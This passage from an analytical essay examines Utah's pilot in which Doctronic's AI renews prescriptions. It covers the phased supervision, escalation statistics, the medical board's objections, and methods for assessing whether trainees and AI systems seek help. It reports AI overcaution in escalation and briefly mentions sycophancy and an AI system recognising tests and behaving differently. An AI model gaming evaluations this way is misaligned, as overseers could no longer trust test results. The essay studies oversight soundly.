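| Prescription | The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose | The patient gets the same email address |
| Pharmacy records | The AI checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription | A doctor takes over if the dose or schedule has changed |
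| Clinical questions | The AI interviews the patient and applies clinical guidelines | A doctor takes over |
| Pharmacy | The AI sends the renewal, labelled as coming from an AI | The pharmacist can refer it to a doctor |

The interview covers eight points. The AI confirms the drug, how the patient takes it, and what condition it treats. It asks whether the drug is still working and about side effects, allergies, symptoms, and other medicines or supplements that might interact with the drug. It also asks about recent changes in the patient's health and whether they have had any blood tests the drug requires. The AI can't change a dose, start a new drug, or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

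When a patient fails the identity or prescription check, the system abstains without escalating the case to a doctor. Someone whose medication label has worn off could run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for technical support.

Under Part 3B of the agreement's Schedule B, the AI must escalate a case to a doctor when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. For example, a patient taking lisinopril for blood pressure who reports a swollen lip may be having a dangerous reaction to it. The agreement doesn't include the thresholds, so a reader can't tell which cases are complex enough to be escalated.

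Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal they are worried about. These routes work even when the AI has detected no problem, like the Harvard rule that lets a nurse's request trigger a call to the attending physician.

### How far the pilot has got

The agreement loosens supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Patients, in the signed text | What doctors review |
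|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives anything |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Phase two resembles what American residency rules call oversight.

The threshold in the signed text is the first 250 patients overall, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes it the same way. In practice, though, the threshold applies to each class of drug. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine classes before leaving phase one, and Fortune reports that the company describes the threshold as the first 250 in each category. The drug list attached to the agreement does have nine classes, from heart drugs to eye drops,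 and the state can amend the company's plan in writing. The working threshold is therefore at least 2,250 renewals.

Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed text requires doctors to review every case.

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare still placed it in phase one, and later figures suggest that it hasn't left. By the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals. Even spread evenly, that is fewer than 67 in each class. At that pace the system would need almost three years to reach 2,250, and the agreement can last at most two. (If the state counts requests instead of completed renewals, there had been 2,317, barely enough even if patients wanted eye drops as often as heart drugs.)

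The original 12 months ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the service as still available in November, which implies that the state extended the agreement.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before phase two can begin. Officials will have to decide what counts as consistent, much as a residency programme's competence committee decides when a resident is ready.

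### The first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons including complications and the need for new lab tests. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a test result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

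These percentages are enough to estimate how well the AI chose which cases to escalate. The table applies them to 1,000 requests and gives two estimates. One counts every renewal that the first doctor questioned as a missed escalation, and the other counts only those that both doctors questioned.

| Per 1,000 requests | First doctor's standard | Two-doctor standard |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a human | 258 | 215 |
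| Escalated correctly | 193 | 193 |
| Missed | 65 | 22 |
| Escalated needlessly | 87 | 87 |
| Share of needed escalations made | 75% | 90% |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 69% | 69% |

Escalating 280 cases at random would have caught only 28% of those that needed a human. The AI escalated 11% or 12% of the cases it could have handled. Its figures are close to those of trainee B, who asked for help with 80% of the cases B would have got wrong and 10% of the rest.

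The two-doctor standard overstates the AI's performance, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 655 that the first had approved, and one approval was enough. If second doctors had questioned 5% of those 655, or 33, and an objection from either doctor meant that a case needed a human, the AI would have caught 66% of such cases.

Doctors often disagree about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it less likely that all 65 questioned renewals were clear mistakes, but it doesn't show which doctor was right.

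The published percentages come without a sample size, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample was 300 cases, both doctors questioned only six or seven renewals, and three or four more would have lowered the 90% to about 85%. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, so the company was in effect evaluating its own system. The state has since begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

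### The figures to September

Nonalgorithmic also reports later figures that Doctronic gave to the state and that the broadcaster KUER published on 22 October 2026. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or under 26%. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72% unless many requests never reached a decision, or "completed" has a narrower meaning than "recommended for renewal".

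If the 600 were 72% of the cases that reached a decision, there would have been about 830 such cases. Almost 1,500 requests would have ended earlier, perhaps because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. The escalation figures wouldn't include those patients, so a system could score well on escalation while leaving most of its users without a renewal or a doctor.

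Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed had safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was above 2%, not far from the 3% in the first results.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. In phase one this is weak evidence about the AI, because a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In early analyses, the company rated the AI's disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. These ratings also come from the company, but they are more useful because they concern what the AI would have done alone.

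In phase three, doctors would find few of the cases the AI should have escalated but didn't. If the AI performed as it did in the first five months, it would renew 720 of every 1,000 prescriptions, including 22 that both doctors would have questioned. A 5% to 10% sample would contain one or two of those 22 on average. The quarterly analysis would miss the rest because it covers only cases the AI escalated.

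Doctronic could also change how often the AI escalates. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. Suppose tuning removed half of the 87 needless escalations but also a tenth of the 193 correct ones. Doctors would have about 63 fewer cases to handle, but the misses on the two-doctor standard would almost double, from 22 to 41. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a doctor's time and the harm from a bad renewal. The company saves money when its doctors handle fewer cases, so it shouldn't make that choice alone. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

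### What the medical board objected to

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was running. (The letter dates the agreement to January, more than two months after the signatures on it.)

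The state refused the next day. It replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if safety declined. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's argument was mainly about renewals without a doctor, which don't begin until later. The state will need a different answer before it lets the pilot leave phase one, and that answer would have to address how well the AI escalates.

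The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press an example (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. A patient who doesn't know about the ulcer may answer every question truthfully and still lead the AI to renew the drug.

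### Rules and unseen information

In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues observe that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They conclude that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

The same gap affects the pilot's results. According to TechTarget, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed that a patient's kidneys were failing, a doctor working only from its summary might miss it too, and the case would count as an agreement. Suppose 20 patients in every 1,000 had a serious problem that neither the AI nor the reviewers could detect. The AI would then have made 82% of the needed escalations instead of 90% on the two-doctor standard. Doctors can notice that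 a test is missing, as they did in some of the 9%, but they can't know what it would have shown.

The state accepted much of this criticism in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's instruction to stop a drug. The office acknowledges that these gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

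The memo considers three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video appointment. It could require the company to recommend one of these but let patients refuse both, with a recorded reason. Or it could leave the rules unchanged. The memo recommends the second option, partly because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

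It also argues that ordinary care is often no better informed. A covering doctor may approve renewals from a queue with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. This fairly answers anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. It is less convincing for a patient who uses the service repeatedly, because the emergency refill is meant to bridge a gap, while the pilot renews prescriptions for up to 90 days at a time.

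The memo's weakest claim is that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself says kidney function is relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that Nonalgorithmic mentions as needing blood tests. The memo also proposes requiring laboratory tests to renew several other drugs on the list.

Those proposed conditions are the most useful part of the memo for deciding when the AI should escalate.

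| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (which reduce clotting) | Questions about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and twice a year after that; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone, taken long term | A doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
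| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) | Removal from the list |

Asking about bleeding helps only if the patient has noticed some. A visit at day 90 is better protection against Smith's undiagnosed ulcer because it happens whether or not the patient or the AI has noticed anything. The Harvard trigger card has the same advantage. The state's later slides list one drug removed from the formulary and a clarified process for others, but don't give the final rules.

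### Do trigger rules amount to a disposition to ask?

Doctronic's system escalates because its developer, and increasingly the state, has decided in advance which cases should go to a doctor. A supervisor who trusts a resident to call for help relies on the resident to recognise when it is needed, including in cases nobody has listed.

A patient who takes glipizide for diabetes might mention during the interview that she is about to begin a religious fast. Glipizide can lower blood sugar dangerously in someone who isn't eating. If the rules cover side effects, interactions and changed doses but not fasting, a system that only follows the rules will renew the drug. One with something like a resident's disposition would treat the fast as a reason to refer her.

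The agreement calls for some escalations that follow a fixed rule and some that require interpretation. A program can compare two doses without judgement, but it has to interpret the patient's answers to decide whether a case is clinically complex or whether information conflicts. The published results don't separate the two kinds of escalation, so the 75% and 90% figures can't show whether the AI would have caught the fasting patient.

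For a narrow task, this may not matter much. The state needs the right cases to reach a doctor, whatever the system's reason for sending them. Fixed rules also have some advantages over a resident's judgement. Officials can read and change the rules, which also avoid the risk that a resident will be too embarrassed to wake someone for help. If renewals rarely produce surprises, good rules plus a doctor's visit every few months could be safer than a system that relies on its own assessment of when it is unsure.

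The objection becomes stronger as the task widens. If a resident reliably asks for help, a supervisor has some reason to expect the same on an unfamiliar ward, although the evidence on self-monitoring suggests checking again. But a system's rule about blood thinners gives no reason to expect it to recognise a dangerous rash. The pilot has mainly shown the state how well Doctronic wrote its rules for about 190 drugs.

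Besides noticing problems and asking for help, supervisors want a truthful account, and the agreement's requirements for one are fairly demanding. The system must log every decision, and during the first two phases doctors must check whether it took the medication history accurately. A log would show whether the AI asked about bleeding, while supervisors usually have less evidence of what a resident asked a patient.

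### Licensing an AI as if it were a clinician

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) proposes replacing arrangements like Utah's with a form of licence. He argues that a system which interprets tests, advises patients and adjusts doses is more like a practitioner than a medical device with one measurable function. He wants national standards for what an AI must be able to do before it practises, tests of that ability, and monitoring afterwards. Passing a medical exam wouldn't be enough, because the tests would also have to check for invented facts, erratic performance and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is a particular risk when a patient has come for a refill.

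He compares the current situation to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report showed how widely medical schools varied in quality. In his view, companies now set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study the results after release.

That criticism fits the later phases of the Utah pilot better than phase one, in which doctors measure the AI's performance before it acts alone. But Bressman is right about the benchmarks. Doctronic proposed the measures, its own doctors supplied the first results, and the agreement contains no pass mark. If the AI had a 90% catch rate, a state official would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that was good enough to move the pilot to phase two.

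Utah is considering its own licence for AI. The state's slides for the medical board describe a model in which the federal Food and Drug Administration evaluates an AI's training, the state monitors it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules as it does for doctors. Another model would keep the AI permanently under a physician's supervision, and two more rely on clinical trials and on monitoring throughout the system's life.

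The digital residency and Bressman's licence both combine tests at entry with supervision afterwards. They differ mainly in who sets the standard for independence. A national body could make all developers measure missed escalations the same way, so that 90% meant the same thing for every company. A state can start sooner and learn from real patients, but each agreement may have its own thresholds, reviewers and definition of overcaution. According to the slides, about 40 new proposals are awaiting evaluation, which makes a common measure more urgent.

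Neither proposal, as described, tests escalation as a separate competence. A licensing body could require a developer to show what share of the cases needing a human its system refers, and how many it refers needlessly. Independent doctors with access to the full health record would judge which cases needed a human. Without that requirement, a system could pass every test of medical knowledge and still, like trainee A, never ask for help.

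A licence would also need limits on its scope. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system without the scrutiny the system first received. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah has already authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. A first prescription requires a new diagnosis, while a renewal relies on one a doctor has already made, so a good record of escalating renewals wouldn't show that an AI can recognise when a rash isn't acne.

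## How a trainee's readiness to seek help can be assessed

A residency programme has no record of the times a resident had doubts and didn't call, whereas Utah can check the cases that Doctronic's AI decided alone because the system logs every decision. The programme has to rely on ratings, observation, colleagues' reports, conversations, simulations and exams, most of which were designed to measure something broader than readiness to ask for help.

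### Ratings after a shift

After a shift or procedure, supervisors often rate the trainee on an entrustment scale, such as the Canadian one whose highest rating is "I did not need to be there". Rekman, Gofton and colleagues (2016) argue in *Entrustability Scales* that these scales work better than ratings such as "below average" or "above average" because supervisors already think about whether they can leave a trainee alone. In one study they cite, anaesthetists needed 9 assessments to judge a trainee reliably when they rated how much supervision the trainee required, but 50 when they rated the trainee against what they expected at that stage of training.

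Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan. Differences between residents explained only 27% of the variation in ratings, so a single rating is weak evidence about a resident. On a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues estimated that the dependability of a set of ratings covering several supervisors, tasks and settings would be 0.65 with 10 ratings, 0.76 with 20 and 0.80 with 30, and the typical resident had 87.

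A programme can therefore measure overall readiness fairly dependably, but that isn't the same as readiness to seek help. None of the 11 activities in the Taiwanese scheme is specifically about asking for help, and 68% of the rated cases were routine. After a routine case, a resident who would have called about a problem can get the same rating as one who would have hidden it. The rating would be more useful if supervisors also recorded whether the shift included a case the resident should have called about.

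Some scales barely distinguish between trainees. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* describes a tool for assessing pathology residents. The average score was 4.72 out of 5, and differences between residents explained 5% of the variation in scores. On the same forms, supervisors answered "no" 23% of the time when asked whether the resident was ready to do the procedure safely alone.

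ICENet's *I have a bee in my bonnet* (2024) objects to treating these ratings as scores. Two supervisors who rate the same resident have usually seen different patients on different days, so their disagreement needn't mean that either is wrong. This is a good reason to look at a resident's progress over time instead of an average. But some of the disagreement does come from the raters. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a study of trainees in paediatric emergency medicine, found low agreement between supervisors, although each supervisor's own ratings were consistent (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the procedure). Some supervisors were more lenient than others. In Taiwan, 11% of the variation in ratings came from how strict the supervisor was in general, and another 10% from how particular supervisors rated particular residents.

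### Watching the trainee at work

In a mini-clinical evaluation exercise, an assessor watches a trainee with a real patient and then gives feedback. According to *Interprofessional assessment of medical students' competences* (Prediger, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2019), such observations can be reliable enough if several assessors each watch at least two encounters.

An observer can see a resident slow down, recheck a finding or say "I'm not sure about this", details that are unlikely to appear on a form completed hours later. But when the supervisor is in the room, the resident knows that someone is watching and doesn't have to wake anyone to get help. Direct observation is therefore better evidence of whether a resident notices problems than of whether the resident will call about them at night. The result also depends on the patient. Rekman and colleagues point out that a lumbar puncture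 on a slim patient is a different task from one on a heavier patient, although both count as the same activity.

### Reports from nurses and peers

Nurses see residents when no supervisor is there. Residents also consult them before deciding whether to call a supervisor, so nurses know about some doubts that supervisors never hear of. Chiu, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *The Ottawa resident observation form for nurses (O-RON)*, tested a form on which nurses mark no, minor or major concerns about 15 aspects of a resident's work. With four forms per resident, reliability was 0.82. An earlier study in orthopaedic surgery needed eight forms to reach 0.80, and a study at two Argentine cardiology centres reached only 0.72 with 60.

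None of the 15 items covers whether the resident seeks help when needed. The closest item covers whether the resident accepts nurses' feedback and expertise, and nurses raised concerns about this on 22% of forms, more than for any other item. A programme could easily add an item on asking for help, though it might struggle to get the forms back. Chiu and colleagues wanted at least 256 forms from each of three specialties but received only 179 usable forms in total over nine months, three-quarters of them from obstetrics. The nurses chose whom to report on, so the residents they wrote about may not be typical.

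Peers tend to be generous. In a German simulation, students rated each other higher on several qualities than nurses and supervisors did.

### Asking "what would you have done if...?"

A supervisor who can't wait for a difficult case can describe one. Ten Cate and Hoff (2017), in *From case-based to entrustment-based discussions*, proposed a conversation for this purpose. It takes 10 to 15 minutes, usually after the trainee has done the activity, and has four questions, which ten Cate (2021) set out in *Entrustment-based discussions*, a workshop for Dutch paediatricians:

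1. What did you do?
2. Why was it necessary?
3. What were the risks and possible complications?
4. What would you have done if things had gone differently?

For the fourth question, the supervisor might ask what the trainee would have done if the patient had become aggressive, a test result had been completely different, or the trainee had been paged to an emergency halfway through. Ten Cate reasons that supervisors always certify trainees for some situations that nobody has seen them handle, so they need a way to estimate the risk. The paediatricians practised by deciding whether to let a 12-year-old neighbour look after a toddler for an afternoon, a decision for which most parents would want to know when she would phone them.

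The conversation shows whether a trainee can foresee trouble and knows to call for help. It can't show whether the trainee would call, because anyone who has worked out what the supervisor wants to hear can say "I'd ring you". Answers to follow-up questions such as "At what blood pressure would you ring me?" and "What would you try first?" are harder to fake, because they can be wrong.

Fluent trainees may still do better than they should. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* warns that a trainee can hand over a patient confidently and in the right format but get the facts wrong. It also reports that nobody had studied in real workplaces how well a handover's apparent quality matches its accuracy. A supervisor can at least check some of the trainee's answers to the first question against the patient's record.

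### Simulations in which the right move is to call

Simulation lets assessors give every trainee the same difficult case without risk to a patient. In *Validation of a competence-based assessment of medical students' performance*, Prediger, Schick and colleagues (2020) describe a German simulation of a new doctor's first working day. Students interviewed actors playing patients, managed the cases while nurses interrupted with problems, and then handed the patients over. They could phone a supervisor for help. Assessors rated, among other things, whether each student knew the limits of their ability and asked for help in time. The researchers had earlier asked 202 doctors to rank 25 qualities by importance for new residents, and this quality came second.

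In the first round, with 67 students, the average rating for knowing one's limits was 3.39 out of 5 from supervisors, 3.47 from residents and 4.05 from nurses. Nurses were much more confident in their high ratings than in their low ones (a correlation of 0.71). In a shorter second round, nurses said they couldn't judge this quality in 19% of students.

The reliability figures look better than they are. The supervisors' ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, which means that a student who scored well on one quality tended to score well on the others. Good students may be good at everything, or supervisors may have formed one overall impression of each student and scored every quality to match. The residents' ratings give some reason to suspect the second explanation. The residents dealt with the students only at the handover, when the time for phoning a supervisor had mostly passed, yet they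 rated 58 of the 67 students on knowing their limits.

Other simulations focus on emergencies. *Entrustable Professional Activity 10* tests whether senior medical students recognise the need for urgent care and call for help in a simulated heart attack that leads to cardiac arrest. *First Call Simulation* prepares students to be the first doctor a nurse phones about a deteriorating patient. These cases show whether a trainee can recognise an emergency, but residents hesitate most over small problems, and few would worry that reporting a cardiac arrest makes them look weak.

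If calling for help is always right in a simulation, a trainee who calls about everything gets full marks, so the simulation can't detect needless calls. Assessors need to include cases that the trainee should handle alone, and keep difficulty similar across the trainees they compare. In *The effect of time constraints on resident performance in pediatric mock scenarios*, senior residents called the emergency team sooner than juniors did, but the seniors' scenarios were more complex and seemed more urgent, so the difference may not reflect better judgement.

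Trainees in a simulation expect something to go wrong, and the supervisor they phone is awake and waiting. The assessor's position is also artificial, because no real patient depends on the decision to entrust. *The Reliability of Rater Variability* raises the question of what it means to entrust someone in a simulation.

### Examinations that score confidence

In certainty-based marking, students answer each question and say how sure they are. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 medical exams at University College London that used three levels of certainty. The last three columns show the average mark a student can expect at each level, depending on the chance that the answer is right.

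| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | 60% chance | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| High | 3 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.75 | 2.10 |

If a student's chance of being right is p, the low, middle and high certainty levels earn p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 marks on average. The middle level earns the most when p is between 67% and 80%, and the high level when p is above 80%. Students therefore do best by reporting their certainty honestly.

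Suppose three students each get 70 of 100 questions right. An ordinary exam would give them the same mark. When marks also depend on stated certainty, a student who claims high certainty throughout scores 70 × 3 − 30 × 6 = 30, and one who claims low certainty throughout scores 70. The third student claims high certainty on 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and low certainty on the rest, of which 22 are right, and scores 48 × 3 − 2 × 6 + 22 = 154.

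However, certainty-based marking never rewards a student for leaving a question blank. According to Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a blank scores 0, and so does a wrong answer at low certainty, so a low-certainty guess can't lose marks. The scheme measures whether students know which answers to doubt, not whether they would decline to answer.

Scoring students' certainty made the London exams more reliable, raising Cronbach's alpha from 0.887 to 0.924. Among the weakest third of students, where examiners have to decide who passes, the correlation between scores on odd and even questions rose from 0.43 to 0.56. But Gardner-Medwin first raised the scores of students who were over- or underconfident, so that nobody could blame a fail on misjudging their certainty. That is fair in a physiology exam, but a supervisor deciding about a trainee's night shifts would want to see the misjudgement,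 so a programme would have to report it separately.

Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017), in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, made the exam more like work on the ward. They defined high certainty as having no need to consult a colleague or reference, and gave every question the option "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference". The 330 students in New Zealand chose that option for 4.3% of questions, but they had little reason to choose it because it earned no credit.

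Their certainty ratings are more informative. Students would have consulted someone or something on 84% of the questions they didn't get right, but also on 66% of those they did. At those rates, trainee B would catch 84 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 80, but would consult on about 680 cases instead of 170. Many of these consultations would be a quick look in a reference book. Except among the lowest scorers, wrong answers were more likely to be unsafe when students were highly certain of them, so the errors they wouldn't have checked tended to be more dangerous.

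Students could fail this exam for giving more than two seriously unsafe answers with high certainty, however many they got right, but none failed for this reason. With only 20 questions, the exam was too short to be reliable (alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.68), and the clinicians who judged which answers were unsafe agreed only modestly.

Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020), in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, used longer tests of 150 questions. They counted a student's self-monitoring as adequate if accuracy rose with certainty and the student's high-certainty answers were not significantly less accurate than everyone else's. Of 737 students, 71% met this standard on all four tests over two years, and 2.4% met it on none. The standard is lenient, since 16% of the answers that students said they would act on without checking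 were wrong. Still, 283 students showed a different pattern over the four tests for self-monitoring than for knowledge, which suggests that the measure provides information that an ordinary score does not.

### Sympathy, familiarity and confidence

All the methods that rely on a supervisor's opinion are open to favouritism. Moschinski-van Treel, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, held group discussions with 12 residents and 7 supervisors at a German children's hospital. They concluded that personal sympathy and past experience strongly influenced how much supervisors trusted residents. One supervisor said of some callers, "I believe everything", and of others, "I believe nothing".

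Supervisors can legitimately base trust on past experience, and may doubt a resident who has been wrong before. But neither they nor anyone else can easily tell whether their trust reflects that experience or how much they like the resident. One hospital introduced structured assessments partly to make trust more objective, but after nearly three months nobody had completed one. Residents were expected to request them, and some felt inhibited about approaching busy supervisors, which surprised the supervisors. Assessments that trainees must request will therefore tend to miss those who find it hardest to ask.

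Teachers' familiarity with a student has mixed effects on their ratings. In *A pilot study of the generalizability of preclinical entrustment*, which assessed medical students outside the workplace, ratings had a dependability of 0.75 when the teachers didn't know the students and 0.27 when they did. But the familiar teachers' ratings agreed better with checklists completed by actors playing patients (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.16). Teachers who know a student may be using knowledge that a stranger lacks, as well as their likes and dislikes. A programme has reason to collect both kinds of rating and keep them separate.

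Confidence may also differ by gender or ethnicity among equally able trainees, and supervisors may react differently to the same doubt depending on which trainee expresses it. Certainty-based marking removes the effect of supervisors' reactions but not the differences in confidence. Suppose two students each have a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If one always claims high certainty and the other always claims middle certainty, their expected scores are 210 and 160 marks. The cautious student scores 50 marks lower, although the same caution would make them safer, if slower, on a ward.

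Underconfidence was more common than overconfidence in London, where 18% of papers needed a correction of more than two percentage points for underconfidence and 3% for overconfidence. Gardner-Medwin doesn't break these figures down by gender or ethnicity. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tested 89 Slovenian students, three-quarters of them women, and compared scores by learning style but not by gender. Scoring certainty hardly changed the average mark but often changed the students' rank order, and three students worried that it would penalise overly self-critical people. Programmes should check for differences by gender and ethnicity before they use these scores to decide who works alone.

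### Whether the results predict safe independent work

No known study has measured trainees' readiness to seek help and then followed them into unsupervised work to see whether those who scored well were safer. Prediger and colleagues state that they couldn't assess the predictive value of their simulation without observing participants over a longer period. Chen and colleagues examined how consistent entrustment ratings were, but not whether they were related to patient outcomes. Tweed and colleagues followed students for two years, but only from one test to the next. *Simulation versus real-world performance* compared emergency medicine residents' scores in simulation with their scores in real work, but these were overall entrustment scores, and the real work was supervised.

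Such a study would be difficult to run because programmes watch trainees they distrust more closely, so the residents who scored worst would have the fewest chances to make unsupervised errors. A simple comparison could then make a useful test appear to have no value. Researchers would need to withhold residents' scores from the people who grant autonomy, then have independent doctors review a random sample of each resident's later cases, including those in which the resident did not call for help.

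## How an AI system's readiness to seek help can be assessed

Supervisors in a residency programme see each resident face only a few hard cases. Testers can give an AI system thousands, repeat each one in different words and log every decision. But the system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developer may replace it with a new version soon after it passes.

### What a test should contain

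Testers need cases the system can handle, cases beyond its ability, and cases it could handle if an essential fact weren't missing. They can't sort the first two kinds in advance, because what is beyond one system may be easy for another. To tell them apart, testers need the system's own answer to every case, including those it escalates. Eva and Regehr's participants gave such answers, as did the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

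Test cases with a missing fact work best when paired with a version that includes it. For example, a patient asking for more of a blood thinner might say in one version that no operation is planned, and skip that question in the other. A good system renews the first prescription and asks about the second. A system that escalates both is reacting to the drug rather than the missing answer, and one that renews both hasn't checked whether the question was answered. Testers also need cases that no written rule covers, such as the fasting patient who takes glipizide, because otherwise they will learn only whether the system follows its rules.

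The results might look like this:

| Kind of case | Cases | Escalated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's ability | 300 | 30 | 10% needless escalations |
| Beyond its ability | 300 | 285 | 5% missed escalations |
| Essential fact missing | 300 | 150 | 50% missed escalations |

The system made the right choice in 705 of 900 cases (78%), but this overall figure doesn't show how badly it did when a fact was missing. An overall figure is even less useful in ordinary work. If 1 case in 50 needs a human, a system that never escalates makes the right choice 98% of the time.

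### Stakes or wording

A system can pass a test with fixed stakes because it happens to escalate about the right share of cases. To rule this out, testers can vary the stakes and see whether its behaviour changes in the right direction.

The earlier rule for asking gives them some predictions. In the full version that Shaikh derives, a system that would otherwise finish the task alone should escalate when its chance of being right is below

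q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the helper's chance of being right, γ the penalty for escalating, L the harm of an error, T − t the number of steps left and κ the penalty for each step. In the earlier example of a helper who is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold was 92%. If the remaining steps carry a total penalty of 0.02L, the threshold rises to 94%. A system should therefore escalate more when the helper is more reliable, when the penalty for asking is smaller, or when more work remains. Rewording the instructions should make no difference if these quantities stay the same.

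The invented figures below show how often two systems escalate the same cases under two wordings of the same instructions. In this example, the helper is always right and almost no work remains.

| Cost of an error (escalation = 1) | Confidence needed to act | System X, wording 1 | System X, wording 2 | System Y, wording 1 | System Y, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 12% | 13% | 20% | 60% |
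| 10 | 90% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 61% |
| 50 | 98% | 48% | 50% | 20% | 59% |

X responds to the stakes, while Y responds to the wording of the prompt. Moon's small open models behaved much like Y. A hospital that tested Y with only one wording could get three times as many calls, or a third as many, after minor edits to the prompt.

The choice of cost levels also affects the score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained their model at six levels, at which an error cost between 2 and 50 times as much as an escalation. Without the accuracy figure, it scored about 84% overall, despite poor results at the four-to-one level. The likely reason is that acting requires 98% confidence when an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, so almost any accuracy the model makes up leads it to escalate, which is usually right. Testers should include levels at which the right choice differs from case to case,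 and report each level separately.

### How many cases it takes

If a system misses 1% of the cases that need a human, its chance of getting through 300 such cases without a miss is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. In general, a tester who sees no misses in n cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

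The 300 must all be cases that needed a human. If only 1 case in 50 does, the tester has to collect about 15,000 ordinary cases to find them. Checking whether each one needed a human would take 1,250 hours at five minutes per case. Utah would need only about 1,400 cases, because about one in five decided requests needed a doctor in the pilot's first results.

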